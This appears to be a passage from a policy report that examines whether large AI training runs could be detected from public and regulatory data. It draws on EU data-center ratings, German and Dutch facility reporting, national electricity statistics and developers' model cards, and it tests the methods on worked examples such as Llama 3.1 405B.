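(896 + 216) ÷ (800 + 196.4) ≈ 1.116

The site's label stays at A. Even if it showed the exact ratio, the ratio would change by only 0.004, and a cool summer could easily change it by as much.

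A lower grade is no more informative. In the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), which accompanied the March draft, a B means a PUE above 1.15 and up to 1.25. Outsiders who knew that a site's computers used 800 GWh could conclude from a B that the whole site used between 920 and 1,000 GWh, but anyone with that computing figure would have little need for the label.

The size category doesn't help much either. The top category in the 2024 regulation covers every data center above 10 MW of installed IT power, so a 15 MW data center is in the same category as one large enough for the larger example run.

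The water grade could reveal slightly more when a company also publishes the site's water use. An A means at most 0.1 liters per kilowatt-hour, so a site that took in 50 million liters and got an A must have used at least 500 GWh for computing. The grade sets no upper limit on energy use, so the site could have used 600 GWh or 6,000 GWh. Microsoft had lobbied for a looser scale that gave the best grade to sites below 0.3 liters per kilowatt-hour, which would have lowered the minimum in this example to about 167 GWh.

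Microsoft's Dublin data centers use so little water that they would probably get an A whatever their computers did.

The European Commission also plans to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027, according to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The limits under discussion include a PUE below 1.5 for existing data centers by 2030. A data center could meet such a limit without disclosing how much electricity it used.

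### What a regulator could see of the example runs

A regulator with full access could easily notice the larger example run if it took place at a single EU site. None of the EU sites that Meta and Microsoft list used as much as 1,440 GWh in a year. For example, the run would more than double the electricity use of Microsoft's Dublin data centers.

The regulator could also look for sites with enough equipment. At a PUE of 1.1, the larger run's computers draw about 455 MW, which few data centers could supply. But the installed-power field is an annual average, so installing 455 MW of equipment at an existing site on 1 September would raise it by only about 152 MW that year.

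The smaller run would be harder to pick out. It would add about a sixth to the electricity use of Microsoft's Dublin data centers, if all of its electricity were on top of their existing use. The regulator would have the same kind of annual figure as Meta's site table gives, along with installed power, which would help show whether an increase came from new equipment or from heavier use of existing equipment.

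A new data center's entry would reveal the most, because the operator of a site open for less than a year reports only for that period and states how long it was. Suppose a site opens on 1 October, spends 90 days on the smaller run and does almost nothing else before the year ends. Its entry would show about 216 GWh in 92 days, an average of 98 MW. The regulator would know that a load of roughly that size had run there during those three months, which an ordinary annual figure can't show.

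To establish that the load was training, the regulator would still need other evidence, such as the operator's account or the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires developers of some models to keep.

The reports arrive sooner than most companies' published figures. The table assumes that operators meet the 15 May deadline.

| Run | Electricity included | Report due | Time since the run ended |
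|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller run, 1 January to 31 March 2026 | 216 GWh | 15 May 2027 | 13.5 months |
| Smaller run, 3 October to 31 December 2026 | 216 GWh | 15 May 2027 | 4.5 months |
| Larger run, 1 November 2025 to 28 February 2026 | first 732 GWh | 15 May 2026 | 2.5 months |
| The same larger run | remaining 708 GWh | 15 May 2027 | 14.5 months |

If a run falls within one calendar year, the figures that include it therefore reach regulators between 4.5 and 16.5 months after it ends, compared with 6 to 18 months for Google's public total. National authorities may still be checking the figures then, because under the March draft they have until 15 August to confirm that reporting in their country is complete. The public labels come out on the same date, at least 7.5 months after such a run ends.

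Only the Commission can see all the entries. Each member state sees only the entries for data centers on its own territory, so if a developer split a training run between Ireland and Denmark, neither government could add up the two parts. The confidentiality clause might also prevent the Commission from passing the figures to an international body checking compliance with an agreement on AI training.

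Some data centers won't appear in the database even if every operator obeys the law. The March and July drafts both exempt data centers that support defense and civil protection, so a government could train a military model in one without reporting its electricity use.

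## National data-center reporting in Germany and the Netherlands

EU member states can ask operators for more data than the EU database collects, and some publish more of what they receive. Germany's law covers smaller sites than the EU's and has an earlier deadline. The Netherlands publishes reports for individual facilities, and in July 2026 these included a year's electricity use at a Microsoft data center.

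### What German operators must report

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act (EnEfG) of November 2023 applies to data centers with a rated power connection of at least 300 kilowatts, not counting backup capacity. This is lower than the EU's threshold of 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, so the act covers more small operators, but the difference doesn't affect large training runs.

Section 13 of Germany's Energy Efficiency Act gives data-center operators until 31 March each year to report on the previous calendar year. Sites of 500 kilowatts or more first had to report in May 2024, and smaller ones in July 2025. The fields resemble the EU's and cover who runs the data center and where, its size and connected power, its annual electricity use, the share of renewable energy, waste heat, and efficiency ratios such as PUE. No field separates AI from other computing.

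Operators must publish this information and send it to the federal government. They may leave confidential business information out of the published version, but the government still receives it, according to *An E.E.D. update*, an article by the Green Web Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for an internet free of fossil fuels.

Section 12 of the act also requires operators to continuously measure the power that their data center's main components draw. These records would show when the smaller example run started and stopped, but operators keep them for their own energy management and report only annual figures.

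Section 15 requires operators that serve other companies to tell each customer its annual energy use. Suppose a developer rents servers in a German data center, uses them only for the smaller run, and then gives them back. The operator's statement would show about 216 GWh, and the developer would know that all of it went into one model. Like Amazon's carbon tool for its cloud customers, the statement separates one customer's energy use from that of the rest of the building, but only that customer sees it.

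### The register and Germany's missing electricity

Section 14 sets up a federal register for the reports, and the government passes the data on to the EU database. In late 2025 the Green Web Foundation expected a public portal to open in early 2026. Such a portal would show the fields an operator has published for a facility, but it would show a hyperscaler's electricity use only if the company had not claimed it as a trade secret. It is unclear whether any hyperscaler has let Germany publish that figure.

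Germany's reported total appears to leave out a lot of data-center electricity. The Green Web Foundation found the 2023 figure, 4,609 GWh, in the appendix of a European Commission report. The German economy ministry had estimated that data centers and smaller IT installations used 20 TWh in 2024, more than four times as much. About 70% of the companies that should have reported did so, and the Green Web Foundation concludes that the other 30% account for roughly three-quarters of the electricity.

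That conclusion probably overstates the missing companies' energy use. The ministry's estimate includes installations too small to be required to report, and it covers a later year. Some operators may also have reported without giving their energy use, as many did in the Netherlands. Still, the difference of about 15.4 TWh is enough for ten runs of the larger size, so the German total can't rule out even a very large run.

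It would also be a poor way to detect a run, because the smaller run would add 4.7% to the 4,609 GWh, and a single large data center reporting for the first time would add as much.

### The amendment before the Bundestag

The German government wants to cut the Energy Efficiency Act back to what EU law requires, and its bill would loosen several rules for data centers. *Regierung lockert Effizienzregeln für Rechenzentren* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that the cabinet adopted the bill on 24 June 2026. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, first debated it on the night before 25 September. Oder (2026), in *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz*, reports that environmental groups and the industry disagreed about the changes before a committee hearing in October. Later in October, Burtscher (2026), in *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, still described the changes as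 planned and accused the government of giving in to large technology companies.

The April draft removes section 15, the duty to inform customers, but leaves the headings for energy management, reporting and the register unchanged, according to a comparison with the current act (Table.Media, 2026). Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, argues that the current rules for data centers go far beyond EU law, which requires only reporting and a cost-benefit analysis of using waste heat. If that is right, the reporting duty is fairly safe, because Germany would break EU law by dropping it.

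AlgorithmWatch (2026) asked the government to keep section 15 so that customers can make their computing more efficient. Removing it would probably change little for large training runs, because a developer that rents 100 MW has enough bargaining power to get energy figures through its contract and may well pay for the electricity separately. But a government checking a developer's account of a run could no longer count on the operator having prepared energy figures for that customer.

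The draft would also let new data centers meet their efficiency limit with a design PUE, calculated before the building opens, instead of one measured in operation. AlgorithmWatch opposes this too, but the change hardly matters for detecting training runs, because they barely affect a measured PUE.

### How the Netherlands came to publish facility reports

The Dutch government put the EU's reporting duty into national law with a decree, Staatsblad's *Besluit van 26 april 2024* (2024). Operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power report through an electronic form, and the Netherlands Enterprise Agency (RVO) publishes the results online. The first deadline was 15 July 2024, and since then it has been 15 May each year.

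The form covers largely the same information as the EU database. When an operator fills in every field, the public can compare a site's energy use with the power of its installed equipment, a comparison the EU leaves to regulators.

Six weeks before the decree, the European Commission adopted its rule that governments must keep figures for individual data centers confidential. The Dutch scheme probably avoids a direct conflict with this rule because the operator, not the government, formally publishes the data. The EU directive makes publication the operator's duty, and RVO supplies the form and the web page. Operators may leave out anything that the Dutch open-government law protects as confidential business information, and in the first year they didn't have to give a reason.

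RVO warned of some of the problems before the decree took effect. It said that it did not know of every company that runs a data center for its own use, and that it would have trouble telling whether a site was above the 500-kilowatt threshold. It also expected trouble judging which figures were really confidential, since that could differ between data centers.

By 5 August 2024, RVO had published forms covering 69 facilities, all but three of which rented space to other companies, according to Uptime Institute (2024). The second round covered 104 facilities, up from 80 in the whole of the first. Estimates of the number of data centers in the Netherlands range from 184 to 289, according to Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025), although some of these may be below the reporting threshold. The Dutch Data Center Association had expected 300 reports.

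### Blank forms

Uptime Institute found that about 28 of the 104 reports (27%) omitted the data center's energy use, the most useful figure. These data centers accounted for 48% of the reported floor space and were on average two and a half times as large as those that gave the figure. The public data are therefore least complete for large data centers, where a big training run is most likely to take place.

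The newspaper NRC reported in January 2026 that Google and Microsoft were among the companies withholding their figures. Google cited "business confidentiality", and Microsoft said its reporting met the requirements, according to Techzine's *How much energy do Microsoft and Google consume?*.

Two Dutch members of parliament asked the government how large data centers could submit empty forms without consequences (El Boujdaini, Klos and Van Veldhoven-van der Meer, *Vragen van de leden El Boujdaini en Klos*, 2026). The climate minister, Van Veldhoven-van der Meer, replied in April that the companies had done what the government asked. RVO's website and forms had told operators they did not need to submit confidential business information. The EU regulation then required operators to submit everything, but kept the confidential parts from the public. The government at first planned to update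 its instructions only after putting the directive into Dutch law. It later decided not to wait, because the EU regulation applies directly, and changed the instructions for the 2026 round.

From 2026, operators have to give RVO all the figures and mark the ones they consider confidential. RVO treats an empty form as a failure to report. An operator that fails to report gets a warning letter with a new deadline. If it misses that deadline too, the government announces that it intends to impose a penalty.

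The minister refused to ask for the missing figures from earlier rounds, partly because the Commission had already produced its reports for those years. If someone later suspects that a training run took place in a Dutch data center in 2023 or 2024, RVO and the EU database may therefore both lack an energy figure for the site. Judging by the minister's account, figures that companies left out altogether probably did not reach the Commission, although the Green Web Foundation had assumed that figures missing from the public forms did.

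The minister pointed out that grid operators know how much electricity each customer draws from the grid, but the government considers those figures confidential too and gives them only to the authorities that enforce energy-saving rules.

The new instructions make the government's data more complete without making more of them public. Otto Swertz, who heads energy statistics at the Dutch statistics office, CBS, said in a May 2026 presentation, *Digitalisering vs. verduurzaming* (Swertz, 2026), that from 2026 the reports would go only to the Commission. RVO nevertheless published figures for individual facilities two months later. That release fits better with the minister's account, in which RVO withholds only what operators mark as confidential, but the disagreement makes it hard to be sure that RVO will publish again in 2027.

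The number of facilities on RVO's list remains low. *Most major Dutch data centres keep energy usage secret* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the newspaper Trouw and the journalism group Lighthouse Reports found 104 data centers on the list in September 2026, while the industry association counted 186 commercial ones. Trouw estimated that public data exist for only about a quarter of large data centers when those that companies run for themselves are included. The 2025 round also had 104, so the journalists may have used the older list. On 2 October, a member of parliament asked the government to explain the low number (Beckerman, 2026, *Het nieuws dat gegevens over het energie-en watergebruik van datacenters ontbreken*).

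Even so, the Netherlands discloses more than most EU countries. Lighthouse Reports spent a year sending freedom of information requests to all 27 member states and the Commission, and most were refused. Lighthouse Reports has filed a complaint under the Aarhus Convention.

### Microsoft's figure for Middenmeer

Microsoft's oldest large data center in the Netherlands, at Middenmeer, used 1.17 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to RVO figures from July 2026. NL Times' *Microsoft data center uses 1% of all Dutch electricity* (2026), which draws on NRC's reporting, describes the site as a series of connected halls along the A7 highway. Microsoft was the first large American company to disclose this much about a Dutch data center through the scheme.

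The site's average load was 134 MW. The larger example run could not have taken place there in 2025, because it needs 1,440 GWh, more than the site used all year. The smaller run could have taken place there, using 18% of the year's electricity and drawing 100 MW, about three-quarters of the site's average load. There is no earlier RVO figure to show whether 1.17 TWh was unusual.

Google still withholds its figures. A spokesperson told NRC that the company regards the power use of individual sites as competitively sensitive, according to DutchReview's *1% of the Netherlands’ electricity is used up by Microsoft’s data centre*. Equinix and EdgeConneX, two companies that rent out data-center space, have not published theirs either. This also affects Microsoft's figures, because Microsoft is a major customer of several data-center operators around Amsterdam and other western Dutch cities. If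 Microsoft trained a model in a rented building, the electricity would appear in the operator's report, which might not be public.

### Two years that overlap by six months

Microsoft's own site table gives 1.29 TWh for Hollands Kroon, the municipality that includes Middenmeer. That figure covers the year from July 2024 to June 2025, and RVO's covers January to December 2025. Both include the first half of 2025, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

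Microsoft's figure = second half of 2024 + first half of 2025 = 1.29 TWh

RVO's figure = first half of 2025 + second half of 2025 = 1.17 TWh

RVO's figure − Microsoft's figure = second half of 2025 − second half of 2024 = −0.12 TWh

If both figures covered the same buildings, Microsoft would have used about 120 GWh less in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2024. Rounding could make the difference up to 10 GWh larger or smaller.

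Neither source publishes half-yearly figures, but together they would help determine when a run took place. The table shows what the smaller example run would add to each figure, assuming all its electricity was extra.

| When the run took place | Microsoft's figure | RVO's figure | RVO minus Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | +216 GWh | no change | −216 GWh |
| January to June 2025 | +216 GWh | +216 GWh | no change |
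| July to December 2025 | no change | +216 GWh | +216 GWh |

An outsider who saw an unexplained increase in only one of the two figures could therefore narrow the run's timing down to six months. The run would also stand out more, because it is 18% of the site's use in 2025 but about 37% of its use in an average half-year.

The difference gives only the change between the two half-years, not the amount for either. To get the amounts, an outsider also needs to know the use in one half-year. For a new site, this is known because its use before opening was zero. If Microsoft opened a Dutch data center on 1 July 2027, RVO's figure for 2027 would cover only the second half of that year. Subtracting it from Microsoft's figure for the year to June 2028 would give the site's use in the first half of 2028, and subtracting that from RVO's 2028 figure would give its use in the second half. The same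 subtraction would work for later half-years as long as both series continued.

The rounding errors would add up. If figures are rounded to the nearest 10 GWh, each could be off by up to 5 GWh. Ten subtractions use eleven figures, so the result could be off by up to 55 GWh, which is still only a quarter of the smaller run.

### Whether the two figures cover the same buildings

A fall of 120 GWh would be surprising at Middenmeer, where Microsoft has been expanding. NL Times reports that the company already has two newer halls across the highway from the old site and plans to have six. RVO's 1.17 TWh is for the old site. Microsoft's table combines all the data centers it owns in an area, and in October 2025 Microsoft (2025) listed Middenmeer as its data-center location in the Netherlands. The Hollands Kroon row therefore probably includes both the old site and the newer halls.

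If it does, the subtraction mixes a change over time with a difference in buildings. The change at the old site would then be:

change at the old site = −120 GWh + electricity the newer halls used in the year to June 2025

The newer halls' consumption is not public, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Average load of the newer halls | Their use in the year to June 2025 | Change at the old site |
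|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | 0 GWh | −120 GWh |
| about 14 MW | 120 GWh | no change |
| about 38 MW | 336 GWh | +216 GWh |

Any of these loads is plausible for two halls that were still filling with servers. In the last row, the increase at the old site equals what the smaller run would add, but the published figures are the same in all three rows. The calculation therefore can't show whether a run took place at Middenmeer.

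Smaller mismatches would remain even if both figures covered the same buildings. Microsoft leaves out electricity used to test new equipment, while an operator's report to RVO would normally include everything the building consumed. RVO's energy total can also include fuel for backup generators.

The mismatch between buildings is easier to fix. RVO asks for each data center's address and opening date, so if Microsoft reports the newer halls separately and doesn't mark their energy use as confidential, an outsider could add it to the old site's total. Microsoft could also divide its own table by campus. The method would then be most useful at sites where a company and a government publish figures for different twelve-month periods. It wouldn't work for Meta or Google, which report by calendar year, as do the EU, Germany and the Netherlands.

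### Metered totals from national statistics offices

CBS publishes a national figure for data-center electricity use that doesn't depend on operators filling in forms, so Google can't opt its data centers out of the total. According to Swertz, CBS takes the names of data centers from sources such as the industry association and RVO, looks for them in the grid operators' registers of connections, and adds up the electricity delivered.

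Dutch data centers received 5,664 GWh in 2025, or 5.0% of the country's electricity use, according to CBS's *Datacenters verbruiken 5,0 procent van de elektriciteit* (2026). About 50 large ones accounted for 5,289 GWh of this, according to Gore-Langton's *Data centres now use 5% of Dutch electricity, CBS says* (2026). That is an average of 106 GWh each, so the smaller example run would use as much electricity as two typical large Dutch data centers do in a year.

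The Dutch total is small enough to test in the same way as Meta's site table. The last column below shows how far each year's electricity use was from a prediction that it would grow by as many gigawatt-hours as it had the year before. The figures up to 2024 come from the previous edition, CBS's *Data centres consume 4.6 percent of the Netherlands’ electricity*.

| Year | Electricity delivered | Change | Difference from trend |
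|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,747 GWh | +380 GWh | −334 GWh |
| 2020 | 3,183 GWh | +436 GWh | +56 GWh |
| 2021 | 3,730 GWh | +547 GWh | +111 GWh |
| 2022 | 4,306 GWh | +576 GWh | +29 GWh |
| 2023 | 4,489 GWh | +183 GWh | −393 GWh |
| 2024 | 5,093 GWh | +604 GWh | +421 GWh |
| 2025 | 5,664 GWh | +571 GWh | −33 GWh |

In four of the seven years the prediction was off by much less than the smaller run's 216 GWh, and in the other three by much more. An outsider couldn't have known in advance whether the error would be small or large, so they couldn't reliably have detected the smaller run. They could have detected the larger run, because its 1,440 GWh is more than three times the biggest error in the table and a quarter of all the electricity that Dutch data centers received in 2025. An increase of that size would show that something very large had started up in the country, but not where or for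 what purpose.

CBS's total counts only connections where the data center is the main activity. It leaves out data centers inside universities, hospitals and other organizations, whose use CBS puts at 142 GWh in 2025. According to Swertz, it also leaves out electricity that data centers generate themselves or receive through private networks. If a developer powered a run with its own gas turbines, as xAI did in Memphis, the total would not include that electricity.

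Recent figures are also provisional. CBS now puts growth in 2025 at 12%, but the table's figures give 11%. CBS must therefore have lowered its 2024 figure by between 13 and 58 GWh, which is small compared with either example run.

CBS plans to publish figures on the energy use of AI in autumn 2026, according to Swertz's presentation, which also mentions daily load profiles and a breakdown by type of use as possible indicators. A daily profile for the country's large data centers would show the larger run as a 500 MW step on top of an average load of about 600 MW.

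Ireland already publishes quarterly figures. Its Central Statistics Office (CSO) uses meter readings to calculate data centers' electricity consumption, and releases four quarters at a time, once a year. In 2024, data centers consumed just under 7 TWh, or 22% of all metered electricity. CBS notes that Ireland is the only EU country where data centers use a larger share of electricity than in the Netherlands.

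Average quarterly use in 2024 was about 1,740 GWh. If the smaller run fitted within one quarter, its 216 GWh would be 12% of that quarter's use, compared with 3% of the year's. Data-center electricity use grew by about 10% that year, or roughly 40 GWh from one quarter to the next, so an extra 216 GWh would be a noticeable jump. A run that started mid-quarter would split its electricity use between two quarters and be harder to see.

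Quarterly figures can also be added up to match other reporting years. The four quarters from July 2024 to June 2025 cover the same months as Microsoft's site table, so an outsider could subtract the 1.31 TWh used by Microsoft's own Dublin data centers to find how much the other data centers used. This isn't possible with only annual figures, as in the Netherlands.

The Irish statistics matter more because Ireland has been slow to carry out the EU's reporting rules. The Journal reported in April 2026 that it had missed the first two rounds of reporting.

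### What the Dutch total reveals about Google

A national total gives an upper limit on the electricity use of a company that withholds its own figures. Subtracting the 1.17 TWh at Microsoft's old Middenmeer site from the CBS total leaves about 4.5 TWh for all other data centers in the Netherlands, including Google's.

Capacity estimates give a rough idea of how much of that is Google's. *Niet Amsterdam, maar Het Hogeland heeft de grootste datacentercapaciteit* (2026), by the Dutch consultancy Stratix, estimates that Het Hogeland, where Google's Eemshaven site is located, has 405 MW of IT capacity, more than any other Dutch municipality. At full power all year, 405 MW of computing equipment would use 3.5 TWh before cooling, leaving less than 1 TWh for nearly 200 other data centers. Haarlemmermeer, near Amsterdam, has almost as much capacity as Het Hogeland, so Eemshaven's equipment must have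 run well below full power in 2025, unless much of the capacity was added later.

Hendrik Rood of Stratix told NRC that Google's Dutch data centers use more electricity than Microsoft's. If that is right, Google used between 1.2 and 4.5 TWh. The difference between those two figures is enough energy for two runs of the larger size.

Each additional facility that lets RVO publish its electricity use makes the undisclosed remainder smaller. If the same facilities report two years in a row, an outsider can calculate how much the remainder grew. The first chance to do this with Middenmeer will come in late 2027, provided RVO and CBS both publish figures for 2026. But the remainder would still combine Google with Equinix, EdgeConneX and dozens of others, so an increase of 216 GWh could have come from any of them.

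### How late the national figures arrive

The table gives the shortest and longest delays for runs that ended during the period each figure covers. For the comparison between RVO and Microsoft, that period is the second half of 2025.

| Source | Who can see it | Available | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports under the German act | government | due 31 March | 3 to 15 months |
| Dutch reports to RVO | government | due 15 May | 4.5 to 16.5 months |
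| RVO's facility figures for 2025 | public | mid-July 2026 | 6.5 to 18.5 months |
| RVO's figure minus Microsoft's | public | mid-July 2026 | 6.5 to 12.5 months |
| Ireland's quarterly figures | public | around the middle of the next year | about 6 to 18 months |
| CBS's total for 2025 | public | 18 November 2026 | 10.5 to 22.5 months |

Microsoft published its table on 9 July 2026 and RVO's figures came out within days, so readers could compare them almost immediately. CBS published its total about a month earlier than the year before, when it came out in mid-December.

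## Energy figures for single models, and two known runs as tests

Only the companies that train AI models publish energy figures for a single workload, and they do it voluntarily and for few models. The developer states that the electricity went into training, so outsiders don't have to guess. But most of the figures are published without the location or dates of the run.

### What developers publish about training runs

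Many developers release each model with a model card, a short document about how they built it and how well it performs. Meta's card for Llama 3.1, a family of models released in July 2024, includes unusually detailed training figures, which NVIDIA reproduces in its software catalog. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Chip-hours | Power per chip | Location-based emissions | Market-based emissions |
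|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 700 W | 420 tons | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 700 W | 2,040 tons | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 700 W | 8,930 tons | 0 |

The table has no energy column, but multiplying the chip-hours by the power gives a rough figure. The 2025 card for Llama 4 has the same columns. The copy in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* lists 7.38 million chip-hours for two models, which comes to about 5.2 GWh for the chips. Meta announced a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, with these two but did not release it, so the card has no row for it. Stanford HAI lists Behemoth at more than 100 MW during training, and its training run is the one an outsider would most want to find.

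Smaller, open projects disclose more. *Apertus* (2025), a paper on a Swiss model, estimates that the model's main run could be done in about 90 days on 4,096 chips and would use 5 GWh for computing. It also names the computing center, CSCS, which cools its machines with water from Lake Lugano. *LLM360 K2* (2025) gives 430.8 MWh for a run of about 100 days on 480 chips. Dealing with sudden failures in the training process took another 30 days and 129.3 MWh. Few developers count such repairs separately, so two published figures for "training" may not cover the same work.

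Apertus used about a fortieth of the energy of the smaller example run, and K2 about a five-hundredth.

### How few models come with a figure

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) examined 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025. The share whose developers directly reported energy or emissions peaked at 10% in 2022, then fell as more models became commercial products. The paper also examined usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. In May 2025, 84% of the text the service processed went through models whose developers had published neither environmental figures nor enough information for outsiders to estimate them.

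*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose about their main models. Ten disclosed no environmental information, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, gave the energy used in training. AI21 Labs had reported between 570 and 760 MWh for its model in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

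*Hugging Carbon* (2026), the newest count, covers Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a model. It found that developers disclose an environmental footprint for fewer than 0.2% of the site's more than two million models. The paper also tests a way to estimate emissions from the other details developers give. For 292 models with published emissions, about 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the published figure. If an estimate of 216 GWh had that margin, the true figure could be anywhere from 108 to 432 GWh.

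### Figures for a single prompt

Some companies have published energy figures for using models rather than for training them. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that a typical text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. They left training for future work.

Calculating the load on the grid from this result requires the number of prompts, which the study doesn't include. A billion such prompts a day would use about 88 GWh a year, and five billion would use about 440 GWh. The energy per prompt also changes quickly. It fell by a factor of 33 in the year before the study, but Google's *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* still used the May 2025 measurement in 2026.

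Google's method is more informative than its result. Its researchers identified the models behind the assistant, matched them to numbered computing jobs and the machines that ran them, and added up the measured power of those machines hour by hour, including idle backup machines and the building's overhead. Google could probably produce the same hourly energy record for a training run, since that is also a job on known machines.

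Elsworth and colleagues also review what other companies have published. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT prompt in June 2025 without explaining what the figure included. The French developer Mistral commissioned a life-cycle study of its Mistral Large 2 model, counting environmental effects from equipment manufacture onward. A typical response of 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words, caused 1.14 grams of carbon emissions and consumed 45 milliliters of water. Mistral also published total emissions of about 20,400 tons, but gave no electricity figure. The total combines training with a period of use, so nobody outside the company can tell how much came from the training run.

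### The energy figure that the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation that includes the items listed in Annex XI. One item is the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A developer that doesn't know the consumption can estimate it from the computing it used.

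The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, sets out what a developer should record and who may see it. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models.

| | AI Office | National authorities | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used for training | MWh, to two significant figures | the same | nothing |
| Length of training | number of days and chip-days | a range, such as 1 to 3 months | nothing |
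| Amount of computation | two significant figures | order of magnitude | nothing |
| Location of training | no field | no field | nothing |

For the smaller example run, a developer would enter 220,000 MWh and 90 days. The AI Office could then calculate an average power of about 102 MW, or 96 to 108 MW allowing for rounding in the duration. The act covers models trained outside Europe if the developer offers them in Europe, whereas the EU's data-center database covers only European sites.

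The AI Office has to request the information in the form, state the legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities have to make their requests through the AI Office. Both must keep the answers confidential under Article 78 of the act, which protects trade secrets. Companies that build products on a model receive other parts of the documentation but not the energy figure.

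A developer that rents its chips may enter "N/A" if the cloud company doesn't supply the information needed for an estimate, though it should explain what is missing. Germany's requirement that operators tell customers their annual energy use would help fill this gap, but the German government wants to abolish it.

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. Hill (2025) writes in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the AI Office could enforce it from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models already on the market. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The act presumes such risks when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵, so the exemption shouldn't matter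 for runs as large as the two examples.

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that didn't sign still have to document their energy use, but they can choose another format.

The Commission has not yet decided how developers should measure a model's energy consumption. In April 2026 it opened a consultation for a study on the subject. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 15 May. The study could also lead to a public energy label for AI models, but MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* notes that the AI Act gives no legal basis for one.

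The act's biggest gap is that it generally applies only once a developer puts a model on the EU market, so a company that trains a model and keeps it for internal use doesn't have to fill in any form.

### How much electricity Llama 3.1 405B used

Llama 3.1 405B makes a good test because Meta has published figures for both the run and its own data centers. The card's figures for the largest model give:

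30.84 million chip-hours × 0.7 kW ≈ 21.6 GWh

This is too low for the whole facility. It uses the chips' rated maximum, which overstates their average draw, but it leaves out the rest of each server and the building's cooling. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, measured servers with eight H100 chips, the type that Meta used. Even demanding training drew no more than 76% of the server's rated 10.2 kilowatts on average, or about 7.75 kilowatts. Taking the 7.3 kilowatts used earlier for such a server, and Meta's average PUE of 1.08, gives:

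30.84 million chip-hours ÷ 8 × 7.3 kW × 1.08 ≈ 30.4 GWh

With 7.75 kilowatts the result is 32.3 GWh. The facility therefore used about 30 GWh, some 40% more than the card's numbers suggest.

Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* adds that the run used up to about 16,000 chips in a cluster of 24,000, all in one data-center building. At 16,384 chips, the run would have taken at least 78 days and drawn around 16 MW. Spread over a year, its energy equals a constant load of 3.5 MW.

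### Looking for the run in Meta's site table

Meta has not published exact dates for the run. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* gives December 2023 as the cutoff for the main training data, and the model came out on 23 July 2024. Most or all of the run's electricity therefore probably belongs in the 2024 column of Meta's site table.

That column rules out two of the 18 sites, Kansas City and Mesa. They used 23 GWh and 25 GWh in all of 2024, each less than the run needed.

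The run can't be identified from any of the other rows. At 12 of the 16 sites with enough history, electricity use in 2024 differed from its earlier trend by more than the run's 30 GWh. At Altoona the difference was almost five times the run's use. At Huntsville it was only 6 GWh, but the run could have replaced other work there.

Frequent readings of the building's power would have revealed far more. In a passage of its paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Meta describes sudden swings of tens of megawatts during training.

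### Locating the run from its carbon figure

The card's emissions offer another way to look for the site, because Meta's sites have different carbon intensities. For the 405B model, the intensity is:

8,930 tons ÷ 21,588 MWh = 0.414 tons per MWh

Six of Meta's sites had an intensity within 2% of this in 2024.

| Site | Intensity, 2024 | Electricity, 2024 | The run's 30.4 GWh as a share | Difference from trend |
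|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Albany, Ohio | 0.416 t/MWh | 521 GWh | 5.8% | −362 GWh |
| DeKalb, Illinois | 0.416 t/MWh | 372 GWh | 8.2% | +111 GWh |
| Gallatin, Tennessee | 0.409 t/MWh | 360 GWh | 8.4% | +133 GWh |
| Huntsville, Alabama | 0.409 t/MWh | 866 GWh | 3.5% | +6 GWh |
| Altoona, Iowa | 0.420 t/MWh | 1,585 GWh | 1.9% | +142 GWh |
| Sarpy, Nebraska | 0.420 t/MWh | 1,258 GWh | 2.4% | −30 GWh |

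At first sight, this narrows the search from 18 sites to six. But it works only if Meta calculated the emissions from the chips' rated power alone, and the documents are unclear about that. The card describes the 700 watts as "adjusted for power usage efficiency", yet 700 watts is simply the chip's rating. Meta may have added the overhead in a separate step. The answer changes with the energy figure behind the emissions:

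| Energy behind the emissions | Implied intensity | Meta sites within 2% in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone, 21.6 GWh | 0.414 t/MWh | the six sites above |
| Chips and building overhead, 23.3 GWh | 0.383 t/MWh | Stanton Springs |
| Whole facility, 30.4 GWh | 0.294 t/MWh | Clonee, Eagle Mountain, Prineville |

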